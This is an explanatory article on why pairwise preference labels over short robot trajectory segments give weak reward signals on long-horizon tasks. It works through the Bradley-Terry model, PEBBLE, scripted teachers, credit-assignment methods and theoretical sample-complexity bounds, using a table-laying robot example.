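# Why single pairwise preferences over robot trajectory segments give weak reward signals on long-horizon tasks

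## How a robot's reward is learned from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train robots, game-playing programs and other systems that act, using judgements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number computed at every step that measures how good the step was. A training algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. People who could not write such a function can usually still recognise good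 behaviour when they see it. So a person compares recordings, a program fits a reward function to the answers, and the robot trains on that function.

### A robot lays a table

Suppose a robot arm has to lay a table for one. It must take a plate from a rack and set it in front of the chair, then put a fork on the left, a knife on the right and a glass above the knife. Ten times a second (all numbers in this example are invented), the robot reads its cameras and joint sensors and sends a command to its motors. One reading and one command make a step. The policy is the function that turns readings into commands, and training changes this function.

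An attempt at the whole job takes two minutes, or 1,200 steps. A trajectory is the full record of what the robot observed and did in those steps. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the 15 steps in which the gripper closes on the plate. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, and a segment's partial return is the sum over that segment.

Laying a table is a long-horizon task. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, defines such a task as one in which a single full instruction requires several subgoals in sequence. It measures the horizon by the number of subgoals, which ranges from one to ten across its tasks. The table-laying task above has four, or eight if picking up and putting down count separately. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, makes a similar distinction between tasks that use one skill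 and tasks that need several coordinated skills. *RoboHorizon* (2025) adds dependence between the parts. In its example of taking shoes out of a box, the robot must open the box before it can start on the first shoe.

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to how hard its reward is to learn from comparisons. A simulated animal that runs for a thousand steps does the same thing throughout, while a robot laying a table passes through stages, each with its own subgoal, such as reaching, grasping and placing.

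### The training loop

Much current work still follows the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI and DeepMind. Two neural networks take part. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, a learned function that gives every step a score and stands in for the reward that nobody wrote. For the table, the loop runs like this:

1. The robot acts under its current policy and a program stores the trajectories. At the beginning the policy is random, so the arm mostly waves about.
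2. The program cuts segments from the trajectories and chooses pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.
3. A person watches the two segments as short clips and says which is better. One such answer is a single comparison.
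4. The program adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards. The robot acts again, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

In the original experiments, the person could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, while the program discarded "can't tell" answers. Some later papers do not distinguish between the two. *SENIOR* (2025), for instance, records a pair that the person finds incomparable as half a vote for each clip.

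Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy soon reached situations that no early clip had shown. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

### The Bradley-Terry model and one label worked by hand

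Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores for single steps with a person's verdict on a whole clip. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the score that the reward model gives to observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

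$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums (the predicted partial returns), the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, the logistic function of their difference. Equal sums give a probability of one half. The Elo system in chess uses the same principle to estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their ratings.

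Fitting then means choosing $\hat r$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. Write $p$ for the predicted probability above. A single answer adds to the loss the amount

$$\ell = -\bigl[\, m \ln p + (1-m) \ln (1-p) \,\bigr],$$

where $m$ records the answer: 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the person chose the second, and one half for a tie. The total loss is the sum of these amounts over all the answers collected so far.

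This example compares two clips of the table-laying robot, shortened to three steps each to keep the sums simple. In clip A, the arm carries the plate towards the table, and the current reward model scores the steps 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1.2. In clip B, the arm hovers and then brushes against the glass, and the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, for a total of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The person chooses A, so the loss for this label is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person had chosen B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and for a tie it would have been the average of the two, 0.81. Training lowers the loss by increasing the difference in favour of A. If an update raises the difference from 1.0 to 1.5, the predicted chance rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

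The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score changes no prediction if the segments are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. Using an unweighted sum also means assuming that the person doesn't care when in a segment something happens. Christiano and colleagues note this assumption and say that discounting some steps would have been just as reasonable. When the difference in summed scores is large, the formula gives almost no chance that the person will pick the lower-scoring segment. To correct for this, they assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71, and it keeps every prediction below 0.95 however large the difference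 is.

This approach is still current. *PrefO2O* (2026) formulates its problem with the same summed rewards, Bradley-Terry probability and loss. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls the 2017 design, a network that scores one step at a time, the standard architecture for a reward model.

### What the first experiments found, and why the clips were short

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight robotics tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on seven Atari games. Each task came with a true reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure the result. Most labelers were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair.

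On the simulated robots, training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels from a program that answered according to the true reward, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The evidence on human labels is weaker than the rest because each of those curves shows a single run, while the others average five runs, and because one of the paper's authors gave the answers on two of the tasks.

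The Atari results were more mixed. People gave 5,500 labels per game. On the driving game Enduro, where the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, training with human labels worked better than training the standard algorithm on the true reward. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* lists Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all". Christiano and colleagues report that training with the program's labels improved play on Breakout substantially, though never to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning.

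In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. No benchmark reward for this existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, which is a fair measure, since a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit.

These robot tasks are not long-horizon tasks in the sense defined above, because each goal in the contractors' instructions applies at every moment. The cheetah should run to the right as fast as possible, the pendulum should point up, and the arm in Reacher should keep its green dot close to a red one. Any 1.5-second clip therefore shows whether the robot is meeting its goal. Where two criteria could conflict, the instructions ranked them in advance. For the one-legged robot's ordinary running task, contractors were to judge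 movement to the right first and use height only to break ties.

All clips lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. Clips of simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and Atari clips lasted 25 steps. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by weighing labelling time against information. With very short clips, people spend most of their time working out what is going on, so shortening the clip further saves almost no time. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range.

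They also tried segments of a single step. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels from the program, single frames gave much worse results than clips, and matching the clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. In general, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Doubling a clip's length therefore less than doubles its benefit, while past the threshold it takes the labeller twice as long to judge. This argument is about labelling time on tasks where every moment resembles every other, so it does not establish that 1.5 seconds is enough to judge a robot halfway through laying a table.

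### What PEBBLE changed

Several thousand answers are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect anywhere else. DeepMind wrote that the method would need fewer answers before it could be used on real-world problems. *PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, addressed this problem and became the usual starting point for later methods. It kept the pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model but changed other parts of the training process.

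The first labels in the 2017 loop compare clips of random movement, such as an arm twitching beside the dish rack, and these comparisons can teach the reward model very little. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without human labels, in which the policy trains on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark by the same three researchers and Anca Dragan, gives the formula as $r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$, where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those already visited. The reward is larger when a state lies further from its neighbours. By the time people start comparing clips, the arm has at least touched the plate and moved around the table, so the clips differ in ways that a person can judge.

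PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done, because they cope better with a changing reward function. But these algorithms need more data, since they use each batch of experience only once. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Each stored step carries a score from the reward model that was current at the time. An early model may have given a high score to the arm hovering over the rack, and that outdated score would keep shaping the policy. PEBBLE therefore relabels the stored steps, rescoring everything in the buffer after each update of the reward model.

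Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE beat a modernised version of the 2017 method in most environments, with the largest gains on robotic manipulation. Both methods had the exploratory phase in these tests, so the gap most plausibly comes from PEBBLE's reuse of old data. Manipulation still took far more labels than walking. They allowed PEBBLE 500 to 2,000 comparisons for the walking tasks and 10,000 to 20,000 for pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole, both short tasks with one goal.

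### Scripted teachers

Budgets of that size are why people seldom answer the questions in benchmark experiments. At 3 to 5 seconds an answer, 10,000 comparisons take one person between 8 and 14 hours, and Lee and colleagues ran every setting ten times. Researchers instead use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and immediately picks the segment with the larger sum. They can then score the trained robot against the same reward that produced the answers, which they couldn't do with a human teacher because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

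A scripted teacher of this kind satisfies the reward model's central assumption by construction, because its choices depend only on the sum of per-step rewards. Experiments with it can show whether an algorithm recovers a reward from comparisons and how many comparisons it needs, but not whether people choose between clips in that way.

Lee and colleagues called the perfect teacher unrealistic and built B-Pref around flawed ones. These teachers still start from the sum of each clip's true rewards, but they can choose at random with a probability that depends on how close the two sums are, flip 10% of their answers, weight the end of a clip more than the beginning, declare ties, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. Performance often fell when some labels were wrong.

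Lee and colleagues restricted the benchmark to dense rewards, which vary from step to step, because sparse rewards bring further difficulties such as exploration. Christiano and colleagues had already run into one problem with sparse rewards in Atari games, where both clips fairly often had zero reward and the program called a tie. If a table-laying reward were given only once the glass was in place, a scripted teacher would label nearly every pair of 1.5-second clips a tie. Scripted teachers are still used, though. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, for example, gets its labels from one and shows it 50-step segments.

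### Short segments and whole trajectories

The formula works for recordings of any length. If a person compares two complete attempts at laying the table, the sums run over 1,200 steps instead of 15. Some studies compare complete attempts in this way. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford thesis on learning robot rewards from comparisons of trajectories, Bıyık (2022) says an important limitation is that each comparison carries little information, since the robot receives one verdict, whereas a demonstration would supply an action at every step. *SP3O* (2026) notes that people can also give feedback on single states or actions.

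Comparing long attempts takes more human time than comparing short clips. Watching two attempts of two minutes each takes four minutes at normal speed, so an hour yields 15 answers, compared with 700 or more for short clips. Christiano and colleagues reported in the conference version of their 2017 paper that comparing whole trajectories, as earlier researchers had done, takes about ten times more human time per answer.

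The length of the recording also affects what the person can judge. Someone who watches the whole attempt knows whether the table ended up laid, but has to reduce two minutes of good and bad moments to one answer. From a clip of the gripper closing on a plate, they can judge the grip but not whether the plate later fell. Two whole attempts can also begin from the same bare table, while two segments almost never start from the same state, as Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote. One clip may show the robot reaching for the plate and the other may show it setting down the glass, but the Bradley-Terry model still compares their summed rewards.

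## What one comparison says about the steps inside a segment

A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives one clip a 73% chance of being preferred, as in the example of the plate and the glass, the answer carries at most 0.84 bits. Two 50-step segments contain 100 steps to score. Even if the learner knew which segment contained a single five-step mistake, that mistake could begin at any of 46 steps. Finding it takes $\log_2 46$, or about 5.5 bits, so at least six yes-or-no answers.

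The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, so any two reward functions that produce the same difference fit the label equally well.

### Three rewards that fit the same label

Suppose a person compares two five-second clips of the table-laying robot, each 50 steps long. In clip C, the arm carries the glass to the table, and for five steps its elbow knocks the fork out of place. In clip D, the arm carries the glass and touches nothing else. The person prefers D. If the reward model gives every step of D a score of 0.1, D's total is 5.0. Here are three ways of scoring C:

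| Scoring of clip C | Each of the 45 ordinary steps | Each of the 5 knock steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock penalised | 0.10 | −0.30 | 3.0 |
| Whole clip marked down | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Knock rewarded | 0.04 | 0.24 | 3.0 |

The difference is 2.0 every time, so all three give D a probability of 0.88 and add 0.13 to the loss. But they would train very different robots, since a robot penalised for the knock learns to keep its elbow in, while one rewarded for it may learn to hit forks. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) describes the general problem that, with too few labels, the choice among the rewards that fit is arbitrary. The reward can then give the right totals for the labelled segments but the wrong scores within them, in which case it fails on new behaviour.

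The reward model scores observations and actions without information about which clip they came from, which limits how it can spread the difference between C and D across their steps. If the ordinary steps of the two clips looked identical, their scores would cancel, and the whole difference would have to come from the knock. But real clips also differ in the height of the arm, the angle of the glass and many other details, and a neural network can use any of these to give the ordinary steps of C lower scores.

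### Every step gets the same push

The loss function does nothing to single out the knock. Take a label where the person preferred segment 1. Its loss is $\ell = -\ln p$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ and $\Delta = \sum_t \hat r^1_t - \sum_t \hat r^2_t$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -(1-p).$$

Each score in the preferred segment enters $\Delta$ with a coefficient of $+1$, and each score in the rejected segment with $-1$. By the chain rule,

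$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = 1-p \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

The right-hand sides do not depend on $t$, so gradient descent pushes the score of every step in the preferred segment up by the same amount, 1 minus the predicted probability, and the score of every step in the rejected segment down by that amount. For clips C and D the push is 0.12, and it is the same for the 45 harmless steps of C as for the five knock steps. If the scores were separate numbers that all started at zero, training on this one label would leave all 50 steps of C with the same score.

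Equal pushes don't produce equal changes in a neural network, because the steps share weights. Steps that look alike in both clips get opposite pushes, which largely cancel, but D has no step like the knock to cancel its push. Some credit assignment (working out which steps led to the judgement) comes from how similarly the network represents different steps.

With few labels this may not be enough. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that the standard model learned on a simulated box-closing task and found them almost flat within each segment. On a second task, unplugging a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a normalised scale, while the learned rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops pushing two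 segments apart once the preferred one is ahead. But the push shrinks gradually, from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.27 at a difference of 1 and 0.12 at a difference of 2. The equal push on every step, together with the small number of labels (100 or 200 in their main experiments), seems a better explanation.

### How other comparisons separate the steps

More comparisons can isolate the effect of the knock if it occurs in varied circumstances. Suppose the elbow also knocks the fork in a clip where the arm carries the plate, and in another where it returns empty, and people reject those clips too. The height of the arm and the object in the gripper vary from pair to pair, so the reward updates for those features tend to cancel, while the updates for the knock add up.

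If the steps fall into $K$ kinds, each comparison supplies one equation,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (n^1_k - n^2_k)\, r_k = \Delta,$$

where $n^1_k$ and $n^2_k$ count the steps of kind $k$ in the two segments. With segments of equal length, the comparisons can fix the $K$ scores only up to a shared constant, which takes at least $K-1$ independent equations. And a single answer doesn't reveal $\Delta$. It only makes some values of $\Delta$ more plausible than others.

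Longer segments make it harder to tell which steps were good, partly because more kinds of step always occur together. If every two-minute attempt includes both reaching for the plate and gripping it, for about the same number of steps, comparing whole attempts gives little information about whether the reaching or the gripping was good. Short clips can show one without the other.

The other is that a mistake of fixed size is harder to detect in longer segments, because more of the other steps differ too. Suppose the scores of those steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two sums over $L$ steps then has a variance of $0.02L$, which is 1 for 50 steps and 24 for 1,200. The Bradley-Terry model adds noise with a variance of about 3.3 on the same scale. The number of labels needed to detect the knock grows roughly with the total variance, so whole attempts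 of 1,200 steps need about six times as many labels as 50-step clips. For still longer segments, the number grows in proportion to length. This estimate treats the other steps' scores as noise, which is reasonable only until the reward model has learned them.

Experiments don't always show such a penalty. When Verma and Metcalf lengthened their segments from 50 to 200 steps on simulated control tasks, both PEBBLE and their own method performed about as well as before. A scripted teacher gave the labels, so the test left out any difficulty people have judging longer clips. A longer clip also contains more behaviour, which can make up for a vaguer label when most of that behaviour serves the same goal.

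### When the answer is almost certain in advance

A label also gives less information when one segment's return is much higher than the other's. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is $m - p$, where $m$ is 1 or 0 depending on the answer. The average square of this derivative is the Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the difference in return.

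| Difference in summed scores | Predicted probability $p$ | Push $1-p$ | Information $p(1-p)$ | Labels worth one label at difference 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 38 |

When the two segments' scores differ by 5, the logistic curve is nearly flat. An expected answer barely changes the scores, while an unexpected one produces a gradient of magnitude 0.993, about 150 times as large. A single mistaken click can therefore distort the scores a lot, which is one reason to assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random some of the time.

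Longer segments push labels into this flat region when one robot is steadily better than the other. An advantage of 0.02 per step adds up to 0.3 over 15 steps, 1 over 50 steps, 5 over 250 steps and 24 over a whole attempt at the table. If the advantage switches between the robots from step to step, the total difference typically grows only with the square root of the length. If the two attempts are about equally good, it may stay near zero at any length.

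This argument is weaker than the table suggests, because the scale of the scores isn't fixed in advance. Doubling every score doubles every difference without changing which policy is best, and training fits the scale to how consistently people answer. If people choose the better clip 80% of the time at both 50 and 1,200 steps, the typical fitted difference is about 1.4 in both cases and the information is about 0.16. So length alone doesn't reduce the information in a label. Labels lose information when the answers become nearly unanimous, and an experimenter can avoid some of that by choosing closer pairs. The argument still applies to data that mixes close and lopsided pairs, because one scale has to fit them all, and a scale that fits the close pairs puts the lopsided ones far out on the flat part of the curve.

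The table doesn't apply to a scripted teacher that always picks the segment with the larger sum, because no finite scale matches a teacher that never errs. Each of its answers shows for certain which sum is larger, and close pairs are more useful because they rule out more candidate rewards.

### Weighting the steps unequally

Several researchers have changed the reward model or its loss so that steps no longer share the credit equally. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, computes an embedding (a list of numbers) for each step using only that step and earlier ones. A final attention layer turns each embedding into a reward $\hat r_t$ and compares all the embeddings with one another to produce the weights $w_t$. A step's reward can therefore depend on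 what has already happened, while its weight can depend on the whole segment.

With the weights held fixed, the push on step $t$ becomes $(1-p)\,w_t$. The weights sum to 1, so the segment's score is a weighted average, and longer segments don't automatically produce larger score differences. Policy training uses only $\hat r_t$, not the weights.

Kim and colleagues provided the preference labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per data set, by comparing three-second segments of 100 steps. They then trained the policies offline, on a fixed set of recordings without collecting more. Each result below is an average over the tasks in a group, with eight runs per task.

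| Tasks | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze (normalised score) | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Running and hopping (normalised score) | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can (% success) | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer's gain is large in the mazes and small on the robot arm, where the standard model did better on one of the four data sets, with 91% against 87%. The learned weights rose at events a person would notice, such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over. But the experiment doesn't show that the weighting caused the gain, since the network also lets each reward depend on earlier steps. Preference Transformer still did better in the mazes, scoring 50.0 against 26.3, with a scripted teacher that added up the true rewards with equal weight. Kim and colleagues attribute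 that to the use of history.

Verma and Metcalf kept the plain sum and added a second term to the loss. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer as a world model that predicts the next state from the preceding states and actions. It uses the transformer's attention to each earlier step as an estimate $\alpha_t$ of that step's importance. This assumes that people judge a segment by the steps that best predict what follows. The added term pulls each step's reward towards $\alpha_t \hat G$, where $\hat G$ is the reward model's predicted return for the segment.

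With a scripted teacher, this raised the average normalised success rate on six robot-arm tasks from PEBBLE's 0.56 to 0.66, and the average normalised return on three walking and running tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. As a control, Verma and Metcalf spread the return evenly over the steps, which did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, so most of the improvement depends on which steps get the credit. When they weighted the added term so heavily that the labels had little effect, the robot learned nothing.

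However, the estimates $\alpha_t$ measure how important a step is, not whether it was good or bad. They are never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign. If the five knock steps in clip C received 40% of the attention, their targets would be 0.24 each, against 0.04 for the ordinary steps. These are the same values as in the row where the knock is rewarded, and other labels would have to correct them.

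The method of Gao and colleagues, search-based preference weighting, gets its weights from a demonstration. For each step in a labelled segment, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. They go into a weighted sum, as in Preference Transformer, but stay fixed while the reward model trains.

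Gao and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and five runs per task. Their method raised the average success rate from the standard model's 45% to 62% with 100 labels, and from 42% to 69% with 200. With 100 labels, success at closing a box rose from 2% to 47%, but success at pulling a lever stayed at 98%. Preference Transformer averaged only 34% with 100 labels and 39% with 200, below the standard model. Imitating the demonstration alone also did badly on most tasks, so the preference labels contributed to the results. Gao and colleagues also put their weights into a redistribution term like Verma and Metcalf's. This did worse than the weighted sum on the three tasks they tried. On a sweeping task with 200 labels, it reached 37%, compared with 75% for the weighted sum. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, their method reached 56%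 on closing the box and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

The formula works better for successes than for mistakes. A knock gets little weight because it looks nothing like the demonstration. If the knock steps are at a distance of 2 and the ordinary steps at 0.5, then with $\tau = 0.7$, the best setting in the experiments, each knock step gets less than an eighth of the weight of an ordinary step. In a rejected clip, the steps that most resemble expert behaviour therefore get most of the blame.

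On the robot-arm tasks, the larger gains came from methods that used information beyond the labels, either a model of the environment's dynamics or a demonstration. We would expect this from the one-bit limit, because a network that infers its weights from the same labels has more to learn but no additional information to learn it from.

### The theoretical case for judging whole trajectories

Some theorists dispute that coarse feedback is a serious handicap. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare offline learning from the reward of every step with offline learning from only the total reward. They prove that, under standard conditions, using only totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps $H$, and they extend the result to pairwise comparisons.

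The usual worry is that errors cancel. A reward model may score one half of a trajectory too high and the other half too low and still get every total in the data right. A new policy might then combine behaviour so that the errors no longer cancel. How likely this is depends on how well the data cover what the new policy does, and there are two ways to measure coverage. Write $\pi$ for the new policy, $\mu$ for the one that collected the data, and $d$ for the probability with which each produces a trajectory $\tau$, or reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Then

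$$C_{\text{traj}} = \sup_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h} \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}.$$

If the data-collecting robot picks one of two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the right one, then each right action is twice as likely under the new policy, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The whole sequence of right actions is $2^{20}$ times as likely, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about a million.

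Jia and colleagues show that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough. Their proof relies on the Markov property, which means that given the current state, the future doesn't depend on the past. Suppose the robot often reaches the state in which the plate is down and the gripper is empty, by many different routes. If the reward model gave some routes too much reward and others too little, later errors could cancel the earlier ones only if they depended on the route. The Markov property rules that out, so the totals would be wrong and the error would be detectable in the data. A constant error before this state can go undetected if the opposite error follows it, but the two cancel for policies that pass through the state, so they do no harm there.

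For $n$ trajectories labelled with their totals, the error in the predicted return of a policy is at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The guarantee covers returns, so two reward functions that divide the credit differently can both satisfy it if they rank the covered policies alike. For comparisons, the bound gains a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The conditions are that the state is Markov, that the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards and belongs to the candidate set, that one policy generated all the trajectories independently, and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model says.

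*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains an earlier result that conflicts with this argument. According to its lower bounds, step-by-step coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the reward is defined on single states and actions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on that result when it calls offline learning from preferences strictly harder than ordinary offline learning. The 2023 result and the argument of Jia and colleagues can't both hold under identical assumptions. The 2023 paper allows that extra assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward, might remove the need for trajectory coverage. The two may also differ in how the trajectories arise, because the argument of Jia and colleagues fails if the later part of a trajectory can depend on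 the earlier part in ways that the state doesn't show.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy from noisy totals takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when coverage is good. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ comes purely from compressing $H$ rewards into one label, since it appears even in a chain with one state per step and two actions, where there is nothing to explore and no uncertainty about what an action does. Comparisons keep the same dependence on $H$, apart from constants that describe the comparison model over the full range of returns. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but on a fixed scale, longer tasks have a wider range of returns, and the saturation table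 suggests that the constants could then become very large.

They also describe a case where learning from outcomes fails. If a label is 1 only when every stage succeeds and 0 otherwise, the learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, where $H$ now counts stages. When the recorded robot passes each stage half the time, only one attempt in 256 gets through eight stages, and the rest are all labelled 0. This is a worst case, since a robot that passes each stage 90% of the time gets through all eight in 43% of its attempts. A person comparing two failures can also prefer the one that got further, whereas a success label is 0 for both.

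Another concern is the exponential factor in the bound for comparisons, $e^{2V_{\max}}$, which is about 7 when the largest return is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. The number of labels grows with the square of this factor. Jia and colleagues regard this as a property of the Bradley-Terry model, and it has the same source as the flat part of the curve. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose guarantee avoids this exponential growth, which had been conjectured to be unavoidable. The algorithm explores, so it influences which comparisons people make, whereas Jia and colleagues assume a fixed data set. The paper is about language models, where one answer is often clearly better than another, as is also true of two attempts at laying a table if one ends with a broken plate.

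### Do robot data meet the conditions?

Jia and colleagues mention robotics as a field where their step-by-step coverage can help. In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so every state contains its own history and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is no better than $C_{\text{traj}}$. A robot's state can be much more compact. If positions and velocities are enough to describe the arm and everything on the table, how they got that way hardly matters.

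Cameras don't supply such a state, however. The arm may hide the fork, and one image doesn't show whether the glass is slipping. Adding past images helps, but it makes the state more like a full history, which weakens the advantage. A reward model that takes the preceding 100 steps as input, like Preference Transformer, has the same drawback.

The condition of a single policy often fails too. The theorem is about whole trajectories from a common start, but in the usual training loop, the policy changes between batches of labels, and people compare short segments that start in the middle of a task. Some of the robot-arm recordings that Kim and colleagues used came from six operators of varying skill. The way an operator reaches for the can therefore helps predict how well they will place it, even when the arm and the can are in the same position.

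Coverage is probably the most demanding condition on a long task. If no recorded attempt reaches the glass, the coverage coefficient for a policy that places it is infinite, and more labels on those recordings will not help. Good demonstrations cover the right way to lay a table but not the mistakes that a half-trained robot makes. Jia and colleagues can relax the requirement by using algorithms that assume the worst about poorly covered behaviour. The data then need to cover only the best policy.

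Even when all the conditions hold, a polynomial factor can be large. At a fixed accuracy and a fixed range of returns, the number of labelled trajectories in Jia and colleagues' bound grows with $H^3$. Going from 50 steps to the 1,200 of the table task multiplies that number by almost 14,000. A real task may need far fewer trajectories than this upper bound, but the bound can't establish that a few hundred comparisons are enough to train a robot to lay a table.

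## What a person's choice between two segments records

The guarantees of Jia and colleagues hold only if people answer as the Bradley-Terry model says, by comparing the summed rewards of two segments. Suppose a person watches two clips of the table-laying robot and picks the one with the lower sum. They may have pressed the wrong key, guessed because the clips looked so alike, or judged mainly by the last half-second, which they remembered best. Or they may have judged something other than summed reward, such as whether the robot was about to succeed, or how careful it was when the reward is based on speed. The label is the same in every case, but whether more labels would help depends on the reason.

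### Scripted teachers with human faults

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure the damage from such faults. Its scripted teachers start from a weighted sum of each segment's true rewards,

$$G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t), \qquad P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the segment. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the larger sum ever more reliably. Each flawed teacher departs from the perfect one in a single way, so the benchmark isolates the effect of each fault.

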